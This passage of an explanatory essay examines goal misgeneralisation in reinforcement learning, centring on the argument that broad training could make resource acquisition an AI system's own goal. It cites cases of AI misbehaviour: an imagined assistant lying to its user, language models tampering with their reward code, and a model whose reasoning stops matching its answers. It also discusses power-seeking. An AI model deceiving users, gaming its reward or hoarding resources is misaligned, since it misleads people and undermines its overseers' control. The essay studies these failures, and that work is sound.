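# How AI systems can learn the wrong goal from features that accompany reward, with resource acquisition as the main example

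## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system skilfully pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training rewards were correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a maze game called Keys and Chests. The game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

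Keys in a game are a simple example of a resource, which is anything a system can gather now and use for many purposes later. Money, computing power and tools are also resources. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suggest that a system trained on many real tasks could come to pursue resources as a goal, because gathering them leads to reward in so many of those tasks. Their argument is only a few sentences long, but it relies on several ideas from reinforcement learning.

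### How reward shapes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes its situation and acts, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. Designers may write the reward function by hand or fit it to people's judgements. The agent chooses its actions using a learned rule called the policy, which in modern systems is encoded in the parameters of a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the aim as finding the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

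One of the earliest training methods, REINFORCE, shows how this works. The agent first plays through an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish, using its current policy. The training program then adds up the rewards that followed each action. This total is the action's return, $G$. Finally the program adjusts the parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

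Here $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a return of +1 makes the action more probable in that situation and a return of −1 makes it less probable. The program repeats this over many episodes. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the gradient formula behind REINFORCE is the foundation of almost all methods that optimise a policy directly.

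Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The update makes some actions more likely and others less, but the formula does not specify what the policy should pursue. The return also credits actions taken well before the reward. In the maze, a step towards a key becomes more likely because the agent later opened a chest, even though collecting the key earned no reward.

The update can only draw on situations that came up in training. The range of these situations, with their frequencies, is the training distribution, and anything beyond it is out of distribution. For the maze agent, scarce keys were normal and a surplus was out of distribution. A spurious correlation is a link between some feature and reward that holds in training but need not hold elsewhere. Several policies may fit the training distribution equally well and still act differently outside it. Which of them training produces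 depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some solutions rather than others that fit just as well.

### Wrong goals, lost skills and wrong rewards

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, and a proxy goal is a different goal whose pursuit also earned high reward in training. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a proxy goal and keeps pursuing it when it no longer matches the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an imagined assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants then, so booking a restaurant usually meant booking what she preferred. Once the pandemic starts, she asks for video calls, but the assistant has learned the proxy goal of booking restaurants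 and keeps pressing her to meet at one. In the paper's invented dialogue, it even tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

Suppose instead that Alice moves abroad and the assistant starts confusing time zones, so it sends her friends invitations for three in the morning. That would be capability misgeneralisation, which is incompetent behaviour in a new situation, since no sensible goal would explain the invitations.

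Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the reward function fails to match what the designers want. If the developers had rewarded the assistant for every meeting in the diary, wanted or not, the reward would favour a week crammed with unwanted dinners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems learned from feedback on their answers. They became better at persuading the people who judged them, but their answers were right no more often than before.

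A system's score on its training reward helps to distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that exploits a faulty reward function scores highly on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. The maze agent, for example, lost time on useless keys. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one designers intend, the one they build into training, and the one that best describes what the system then does. Reward misspecification is a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the last two. Many writers call these outer and inner misalignment, respectively.

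Both faults can occur in one system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites the example of language models trained in environments that left room for small abuses, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. This tampering was an unwelcome generalisation from the earlier, flawed rewards.

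It can also be hard to tell whether a behaviour comes from goal misgeneralisation or from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful questions, so the goal of giving an informative answer fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But they add that OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the reward would be at fault. Similarly, if a deployed system hoarded computing power, researchers would need to know whether its rewards had favoured hoarding before they could call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation.

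### What counts as having a goal

The two papers that established the term define a network's goals through its behaviour, so saying that it has a goal doesn't have to sound like a claim about its inner life.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions that a policy produces. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function, and averaging over many candidate reward functions gives a probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The other treats the policy as a mere device that maps situations to actions, and gives a probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and yet, on average,

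$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tested this definition in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random off it. The definition therefore classified both failures correctly, though they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

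Shah and colleagues define learning the wrong goal in a way that applies to any learning system. In a new situation, the system must still have the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. They count an ability as present if a little further tuning would bring it out. They do not require the network to represent a goal or want to reach it.

Ngo and colleagues' argument concerns policies that plan towards "internally-represented goals", meaning that they consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An agent can satisfy both behavioural definitions without planning in this way, so experiments that record only behaviour give the argument weaker support than they may seem to.

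Whichever definition one uses, the two failures are worth distinguishing because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had learned to follow an expert partner that visited them in that order. When the experimenters turned the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and received repeated penalties, whereas random movement would usually have scored 0 or 1.

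The remedies differ too. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy with two learned parts, one that predicts an action's outcome and one that scores that prediction. Better prediction will probably reduce capability misgeneralisation. But if the scoring part is biased, better prediction only makes the policy more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, which many sources call a "terminal goal", is pursued for its own sake. An instrumental goal is pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for someone saving to buy a house and a final goal for a miser. Their bank statements may look alike for years. The difference shows when the house is paid for, or when saving more would mean losing the house.

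*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the distinction to the maze. Under the intended goal, keys have only instrumental value, because they open chests. The proxy goal values keys in themselves, so an agent pursuing it has reason to take long detours for keys and to collect more than the chests can use. Where keys are scarce, an agent with either goal will pick up keys and open chests.

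This confusion is more likely with resources than with most things, because resources are useful for so many tasks. Under the thesis of instrumental convergence, some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, serve almost any final goal. A capable system might therefore gather resources either because training has made them a final goal or because they help it achieve some other final goal. According to Ngo and colleagues, it is no coincidence that both explanations apply to resources, since whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training for much the same reasons. So observing a system acquire resources does not reveal whether they are a final goal or a means to another one.

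### The argument of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann

The three authors, then at OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Oxford, first posted the paper in 2022 and later revised it. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They assume that developers train a large network on a great deal of data and then refine it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks, with rewards learned from human feedback. For simplicity, they also assume that training stops before the system is deployed.

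Their paper argues in three main parts that such systems will learn to exploit mistakes in human feedback, that they will learn misaligned goals (goals in conflict with human interests), and that such goals would lead them to seek power. The resource argument is in the second part, which describes three routes to misaligned goals. The first two are rewards that are wrong in the same way across many tasks, and fixation on the feedback mechanism itself, such as the recorded score, instead of the work it measures. The third is the resource route, which does not depend on mistakes in the rewards.

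1. Policies tend to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. The correlation need not be perfect, since a policy might learn such a goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails.
2. Training on narrow tasks leaves many accidental correlations, like the one between collecting keys and opening chests in mazes where keys are scarce.
3. Training on a wider range of tasks removes many of these correlations.
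4. Many real-world tasks require the acquisition of resources, so the correlation between resources and reward may survive.
5. Training could therefore reinforce the goal of acquiring more resources consistently, across the whole range of tasks.
6. Human goals offer a parallel. People evolved goals, such as gaining prestige, that were correlated with reproductive fitness (success in passing on genes) in the environment of their ancestors.

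The fourth step makes the argument interesting because it implies a limit to more varied training, the natural remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which both Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues recommend. If resources accompany reward on most tasks worth training for, variety will not break this particular correlation, and each added task that calls for resources would reinforce it.

The step from there to the fifth is less secure. A task that requires resources rewards an agent for getting enough of them, but not necessarily for getting more. Many tasks also have a budget, and an agent that overspends or stockpiles would lose reward on those. A policy that gathers resources only when they help would earn at least as much reward in training as one that pursues them for their own sake, and often more. The argument therefore needs a reason why training should produce the policy that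 pursues resources for their own sake.

Ngo and colleagues write that the demands of real tasks "could" lead to a reinforced goal of acquiring resources. They do not claim to have shown that this will happen, and they attach no probability to it. They call their reasoning "pre-formal" and advise caution about phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalised. They defend reasoning this way on the grounds that neural networks are hard to inspect, new abilities may appear with little warning, and the field moves fast. They describe the version that appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024 as a position paper.

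### Which evidence bears on which step

Mathematical theory can establish whether correct rewards are consistent with more than one goal (the first step) and how widely resources are useful (the fourth). It can also describe the conditions under which a system comes to pursue a means to reward as an end in itself, but whether large networks meet those conditions has to be tested empirically.

Experimenters can test the first three steps directly using small agents in games. They can build a correlation into the training, gradually broaden the training, and see which goal the agent still pursues. Experiments using mazes with surplus keys also bear on the fifth step, but only by analogy, because their designers deliberately kept the training narrow and the fifth step concerns broad training.

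Language models are closer to the systems the argument is about. Tests can show whether they seek resources that a task does not call for, and incidents in real training runs can show whether this behaviour arises without anyone setting it up. In both cases, however, the rewards may have been faulty, or the model may have wanted the resources only as a means to something else. Human evolution involved many kinds of task, which the experiments do not, but natural selection acts on genes over generations, whereas training can adjust a network's parameters after each episode.

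The most direct evidence for the fifth step would be a system that was trained broadly with correct rewards but kept acquiring resources even when doing so reduced its reward and served none of its other goals.

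## Theory of why reward leaves several goals open

Ngo and colleagues start from the claim that policies tend to learn goals that consistently accompany reward, whether or not the designers intended them. The claim is plausible because training adjusts a policy using only its actions and the rewards that follow. If two goals call for the same actions in every training situation, policies that pursue them earn the same rewards, so the reward cannot favour either goal. This is called underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. Inductive bias and chance then determine which goal the policy learns.

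### How much correction a moved coin provides

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and runs and jumps its way to a coin worth 10. Suppose that the coin lies at the right-hand end of every level except for a share $p$, where the game places it at random. One skilled agent heads for the coin wherever it is and always earns 10. Another always runs right, and hits a moved coin by chance half the time. The second agent's average reward is

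$$10(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10p = 10\left(1-\tfrac{p}{2}\right).$$

When $p$ is 0, both agents average 10. They earn the same on every level, so longer training only repeats the tie.

When $p$ is 2%, the agent that runs right averages 9.9. The gap looks small, but it comes entirely from the one level in a hundred where this agent misses the coin and earns 0 instead of 10. Under REINFORCE, an episode with a return of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a lucky detour that reaches the coin has a return of 10 and makes those moves more likely. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels. A 2% share of that is 2,000 levels with a moved coin, and in their experiments this share was enough to make agents much more likely to go for the coin. (The chance of a half is only for illustration. They estimated the real rate by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible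 coin.)

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* generalises this reasoning in a theorem. It calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy ideal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the intended one, so the level gives no signal against pursuing the proxy.

Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses no return on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the best possible average return. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. In the coin example, the average loss on this scale is $p/2$, so when $p$ is 2%, the agent that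 runs right is within 1% of the best.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because it leaves out inductive bias. In the paper's experiments with standard training, agents in two of the three games pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

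The same arithmetic applies to resources. The distinguishing tasks are those in which gathering more than the task needs lowers the reward. If hoarding lowers the reward by 20% on 10% of tasks, the average loss is 2%. If it lowers the reward by 1% on each task it affects, the average loss is at most 1%, even when it affects every task. Budgets and deadlines therefore correct a hoarding policy only to the extent that they make hoarding lower the reward.

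### Why a proxy goal might win

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations. Without that diversity, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail as soon as something changes. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. The correlation in training is necessary because the policy earned high reward there, so whatever it pursues must have gone along with that reward.

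Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real problems call for diverse training, and complex environments contain many proxies. But meeting them does not guarantee that an agent will learn the wrong goal. An agent trained on the same CoinRun levels could still learn to go for the coin.

The first condition is compatible with using more varied training as a remedy, because the effect of variety depends on which features vary. The CoinRun levels had many different layouts and obstacles, which taught the agent to run and jump well, but the coin stayed at the end of every level, so an agent trying to reach the end earned the same reward as one trying to reach the coin.

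Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies because proxies are often easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may depend on simpler features, or on features that suit the network's inductive bias. It may also be denser, meaning the agent makes progress on it more often. In the maze with keys and chests, for example, an agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest.

A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests why a network might learn a simpler goal than the intended one. Reaching the end of the level is simpler than picking up the coin and then reaching the end, so a network could probably encode it by fixing fewer parameters, leaving the others free to vary without changing the behaviour. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. A training method that searches this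 space is more likely to land on the surface. The post's writers call these ideas guesses and had run no experiments. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

A bias towards simple goals may not favour acquiring resources as clearly as it favours running right. A goal of collecting keys involves only one kind of visible object. Money, tools and computing power look nothing alike, so a policy that pursued all of them would have to represent what they have in common. Large language models may well have a general concept of resources, but experiments with small agents in mazes cannot show whether training would give a model a goal based on that concept.

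The argument from density is also incomplete, because the training program never rewards the agent for keys. Frequent keys can therefore help only indirectly, through a process that teaches the agent to value a means to reward as an end.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured which features agents pursue when the reward is consistent with more than one. They trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, so the reward was equally consistent with pursuing crosses and pursuing red things. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, where shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents that had a second stage of training with a different object kept part of their preference for the first object's features.

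Brown and Young describe this pattern with a simple model. After training on a goal object with features $\phi^{(g)}$, starting from no preferences, the value of another object with features $\phi'$ is

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^{2}}.$$

The matrix $S$ describes how readily the network comes to value each feature, and $1/\tau$ is the value that the goal object reaches. Suppose that $SS^{\top}$ gives the cross shape a weight of 4 and the colour red a weight of 1, with no overlap between them. After training on a red cross, a blue cross would have four fifths of the red cross's value and a red ring one fifth. Shape and colour were equally associated with reward, so the difference comes entirely from $S$, which represents inductive bias.

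The model predicted the preferences of 298 agents with one set of 57 fitted numbers. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two. The order of the stages affected preferences, but a version of the model that left out order predicted them almost as well.

These results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one maze game, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. The preference for shape may not hold more widely, since Langosco and colleagues' agents usually followed colour when they had to choose between the two in a maze. The study shows that inductive bias can be regular enough to predict, at least in a small setting, but nobody has a comparable model for large networks trained on real tasks.

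### Shortcuts in supervised learning

Researchers had already studied a similar problem in supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort the training pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. It learned to sort them by location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the objects' positions changed.

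That network was fully connected, so it could treat each position in the picture separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The architecture can therefore determine which rule a network learns from the same data. Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data, the measure of error and the optimisation method as parts of inductive bias. For example, the usual measure of error for classification makes a network more likely to stop learning once it finds a simple feature that works.

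More data often leaves a shortcut in place. Some image classifiers recognise cows on grass but fail when the cow is on a beach. Since cows usually stand on grass, most new photographs would repeat the pattern. Resources and reward also tend to occur together naturally, so a larger training set would weaken the link only if it included enough tasks in which extra resources were useless or harmful.

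D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two reasons a network may rely on the wrong feature. One is that the feature improves the network's score. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks may have carried information missing from the rest of the image, in which case a system that ignored them would have scored worse.

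In other cases, the training data contain enough information for the intended rule to score well, but many other rules score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The retrained systems did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

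When the coin in CoinRun is always in the same place, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that agents learned the unintended behaviour, running right, across several random seeds. Since the reward did not favour either goal, this consistency suggests that inductive bias influenced the result more than chance did.

The problem also occurs in language models trained with reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct for every training question, but the model learned to choose by position. Its written reasoning also stopped matching the answer it selected.

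### Telling an agent from a device

In supervised learning, it is hard to separate what a network can do from what it is trying to do. Langosco and colleagues argue that this is easier in reinforcement learning, because skills correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and goals correspond to a reward function. Their formal comparison between agents and devices comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

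The calculation uses a trajectory $\tau$, a set of candidate goals $R$ and a set of candidate devices $d$, which are rules that map observations directly to actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R w_R\,P(\tau\mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d w_d\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

The weights $w_R$ and $w_d$ say how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the behaviour. For each goal, the calculation assumes that an agent usually takes a best action towards it and sometimes errs, and it averages over all possible error rates. It treats each device in a similar way. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

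$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

A complicated enough device could reproduce almost any path, but a goal can still be the more probable explanation, because the starting weights have to cover every candidate. In one small grid, Orseau and colleagues considered four goals and about $10^{14}$ devices. Any single device therefore started with a tiny weight, and a goal that explained the path equally well had a large advantage.

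Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of behaviour. In the table, a lower negative logarithm means the explanation fits better.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walks to the goal at its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
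| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralisation and the third is a failure of capability. The second and fourth rows have the same probability, so the comparison alone cannot show whether an agent has the right goal. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore also requires low reward. The same method can rank the candidate goals by how well each explains the behaviour.

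The researchers tested clear cases, using paths generated from set rules rather than by trained networks, so the result does not show that trained networks fall neatly into the two classes. They acknowledge that the calculation is difficult in large environments, that sensible weights for the candidate goals are hard to choose, and that systems made up of several agents do not fit the scheme well. In CoinRun, they inferred the goal of moving right from the agent's behaviour and accepted that other goals might explain the same behaviour.

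### Goals or habits

A sceptic might object that the maze agent has no goal of collecting keys and may only have habits, such as moving towards any key in view. Geirhos and colleagues urge similar caution with a rule adapted from animal psychology. They advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes the objection further by arguing that any system with outputs can be described as if it were pursuing some goal. An observer therefore needs an extra standard to decide which descriptions are meaningful, and the choice of standard is arbitrary in nearly all cases. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any measurement of it reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

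Orseau and colleagues accept much of this. They call their definition relative because its result depends on the observer's prior assumptions, and they ask only whether a goal-based or a mechanical description explains the behaviour better. Physics explains a falling stone better, since a desire to reach the ground does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning is easy to state. The easiest way to predict a large enough bundle of habits can therefore be to assign it a goal.

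Brown and Young's experiments provide some evidence that this works for trained agents. Their agents had learned to reach one object at a time, so training did not require them to choose consistently between two objects. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict choices they had not used to set them. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time. Unrelated habits would not usually produce such consistent rankings, but a strong habit of approaching crosses and a weaker one of approaching red objects could. The result therefore supports describing the agents by their preferences, but it does not show that they plan.

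*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses another behavioural measure, which compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. The measure avoids questions about inner states, but the result depends on which task the researcher chooses. When keys are plentiful, the maze agent might score poorly at opening chests and well at collecting keys.

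Ngo and colleagues want their analysis of goal misgeneralisation to cover both policies that plan and policies that don't. For resources, though, the difference matters in practice. An agent with a habit of approaching keys would probably ignore an unfamiliar resource, such as tokens that can be exchanged for keys. An agent that planned to acquire resources could work out what the tokens were for and start collecting them.

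## Theory of how a means to reward can be learned as an end

Resources differ from most features that mislead a learning system because they help to cause success. Grass in the background of a photo doesn't make an animal a cow, but an agent in Keys and Chests needs keys to open the chests that give it reward. The agent is misled only if it comes to treat keys as an end and keeps collecting them when they no longer open anything.

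Ngo and colleagues still list resources under spurious correlations. The label fits in one respect, because the link between resources and reward can fail outside training, as it did when keys outnumbered chests.

### Why causal methods would keep resources

Some methods try to discard features that accompany an outcome without causing it. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one of them, invariant causal prediction. Researchers collect data in several environments, each altered in a different way, and keep the variables that predict the outcome in the same way in every environment. The outcome's direct causes pass this test because altering variables other than the outcome doesn't change how those causes affect it. Grass, for example, would fail the test as a predictor of cows if one environment had cows on beaches.

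Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning. In their example, a dishwashing robot can ignore the kitchen wallpaper but not the position of the dishes or how dirty they are. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can do equally well using only the variables that directly determine reward and the variables that influence those over time. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting the return also requires their velocities, which affect where the cart and pole will be next.

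When a task costs money, money works like the velocities, affecting reward later by making completion possible. A method that predicts return would therefore keep it. A method that looks only for the direct causes of reward could drop it if the agent can observe whether it has finished the task, because its bank balance then gives no further information about the reward. But the agent would still have to track its balance to finish.

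These methods would discard the wallpaper and correctly keep resources. But they select which features an agent attends to, and an agent that attends to exactly the right features may still treat one of them as an end. Zhang and colleagues' proof also assumes that every environment has the same reward function, whereas the argument about resources concerns many tasks with different rewards.

### How credit reaches a resource

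In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent might pick up a certain tool in half of its attempts, succeeding 50% of the time with the tool and 10% of the time without it. Its average return would then be 0.3. Many versions of REINFORCE subtract this average from each return as a baseline before updating the policy.

| Choice | Chance of success | Return minus baseline after success | Return minus baseline after failure | Average |
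|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up the tool | 50% | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Leave the tool | 10% | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The average in the last column is the action's advantage. Picking up the tool has an advantage of +0.2, so training makes it more likely, even though there is never any reward for the tool itself.

This pressure fades as the agent learns. If the agent picks up the tool with probability $p$, the baseline is $0.1 + 0.4p$ and the advantage of picking it up is

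$$0.5 - (0.1 + 0.4p) = 0.4(1-p).$$

The advantage falls to 0.04 when the agent picks up the tool 90% of the time, and to zero when it always does. A second tool that does not improve the chance of success never has a positive advantage. On a single task, this process therefore teaches an agent to gather only what helps it succeed. The argument for a general goal also assumes that the network uses a shared mechanism for many kinds of gathering. Each new task on which the agent gathers too little would then strengthen the same tendency.

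Many training methods also fit a value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation. In this example, it would learn a value of 0.3 before the agent reaches the tool, 0.5 once the agent has it and 0.1 if the agent leaves it behind. When the agent picks up the tool, the estimate rises by 0.2, and the training program can reinforce the action without waiting to see whether the agent succeeds. A frequent step towards reward can therefore shape a policy sooner than the reward does, which is one reason density might matter.

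A policy could also learn to treat the tool as an end through a value function. Ngo and colleagues mention policies that judge their plans by a learned value function instead of a learned reward. Such a policy would favour plans that leave it holding the tool, which would be correct on the training task. But if the value function assigned high value to tools regardless of the task, the policy would still fetch the tool on a new task where it is useless. Including some tasks of this kind in training would teach the value function to take the task into account.

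Training can evidently give a network an internal measure of a means, and chess provides an example. Van Roy (2025) observes in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, that a player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win. The same is true of keeping the king safe. Ngo and colleagues cite research which found that the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, had come to represent the king's safety, among other human chess concepts. This finding does not suggest that AlphaZero would give up a win to keep its king safe.

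### Whether reinforcement creates a goal

Making an agent more likely to gather resources does not necessarily give it the goal of having them. Turner (2022) makes a similar point about reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it pursue reward for its own sake, as many researchers had assumed capable agents would. Turner's test for whether an agent has this goal is whether it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

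Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led the AI to bin the rubbish, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no history of acting to get it pressed. Turner asks why anyone would think the AI had been binning rubbish because it expected a press, any more than they would think, if the room were blue, that it did so because it expected to see blue walls.

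In slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on reward. It has to provide simple signals for learning, but it should also be something an agent tries to achieve. In Turner's view, reward in machine learning meets only the first demand.

The same challenge applies to resources, since a habit of picking up tools could produce all the behaviour that training reinforced. On a strict reading of Ngo and colleagues' definition, an outcome counts as a policy's goal only if the policy pursues it even when doing so does not help it achieve anything else.

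Yet Turner's reasoning allows for resources to become goals. When reward depends on meeting some condition, training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for meeting that condition. On many tasks, one such condition is having enough resources. Turner expects that an agent would optimise "for some aspect of a historical correlate of reward" before it could come to optimise reward. Money and computing power could be such correlates.

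Turner also considers broad training, in which solving mazes and writing sonnets might both reinforce thoughts about reward, while each would reinforce thoughts about its own subject only in its own setting. Ngo and colleagues' argument has the same structure, with resources in place of reward. Turner answers that broad training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the activities, and that an interest in reward is only one motive for doing them. This is a good answer to the claim that a general goal of acquiring resources must emerge, but Ngo and colleagues claim only that it could.

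What a network learns from reward depends largely on what it is already computing when the reward arrives. In another of Turner's examples, someone buys a pizza and enjoys it. If they had been thinking that the shop was nearby, the enjoyment strengthens that thought. If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the enjoyment makes them more likely to act for the sake of reward. Similarly, an agent that buys computing time could be responding to what the task needs or to a general idea that more computing power is good to have. Turner's essay originally explained this process by saying that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that precede reward, but Turner now says this is not true in general. In the revised explanation, reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

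That correction makes the network's starting point more important, because an update presumably builds most easily on concepts the network already has. In Turner's example, an agent that already runs from wolves can learn to run from large furry animals after a bear frightens it. Unlike a maze agent, a language model has read a great deal about money before reinforcement learning begins, so it could plan in terms of money from the first update. Turner acknowledges that he has not yet analysed how such earlier training affects the argument.

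The essay is also limited to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE. Ngo and colleagues describe other agents, such as PlaNet, that rank possible plans using a learned model of reward. If the reward model in such an agent gave credit for resources, they would directly become an end for the agent. Ngo and colleagues also cite evidence that networks can learn to plan towards goals without being explicitly designed to, so an agent trained without a model might still plan.

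Even if training did make resources an end, the resulting goal might be narrow. The forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* uses "kludge" for a patchwork of motives aimed at things that led to success in training. An agent with such motives might behave in training exactly like one that wants power in the long run, because both would do whatever training selects for. After training, the agent that wants power would look for new ways to get it, but a kludge, according to the post, would be unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. An agent that learned to like computing credits as part of a kludge might therefore never try, for example, to persuade a company to build a data centre.

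### A mixed goal that training leaves alone

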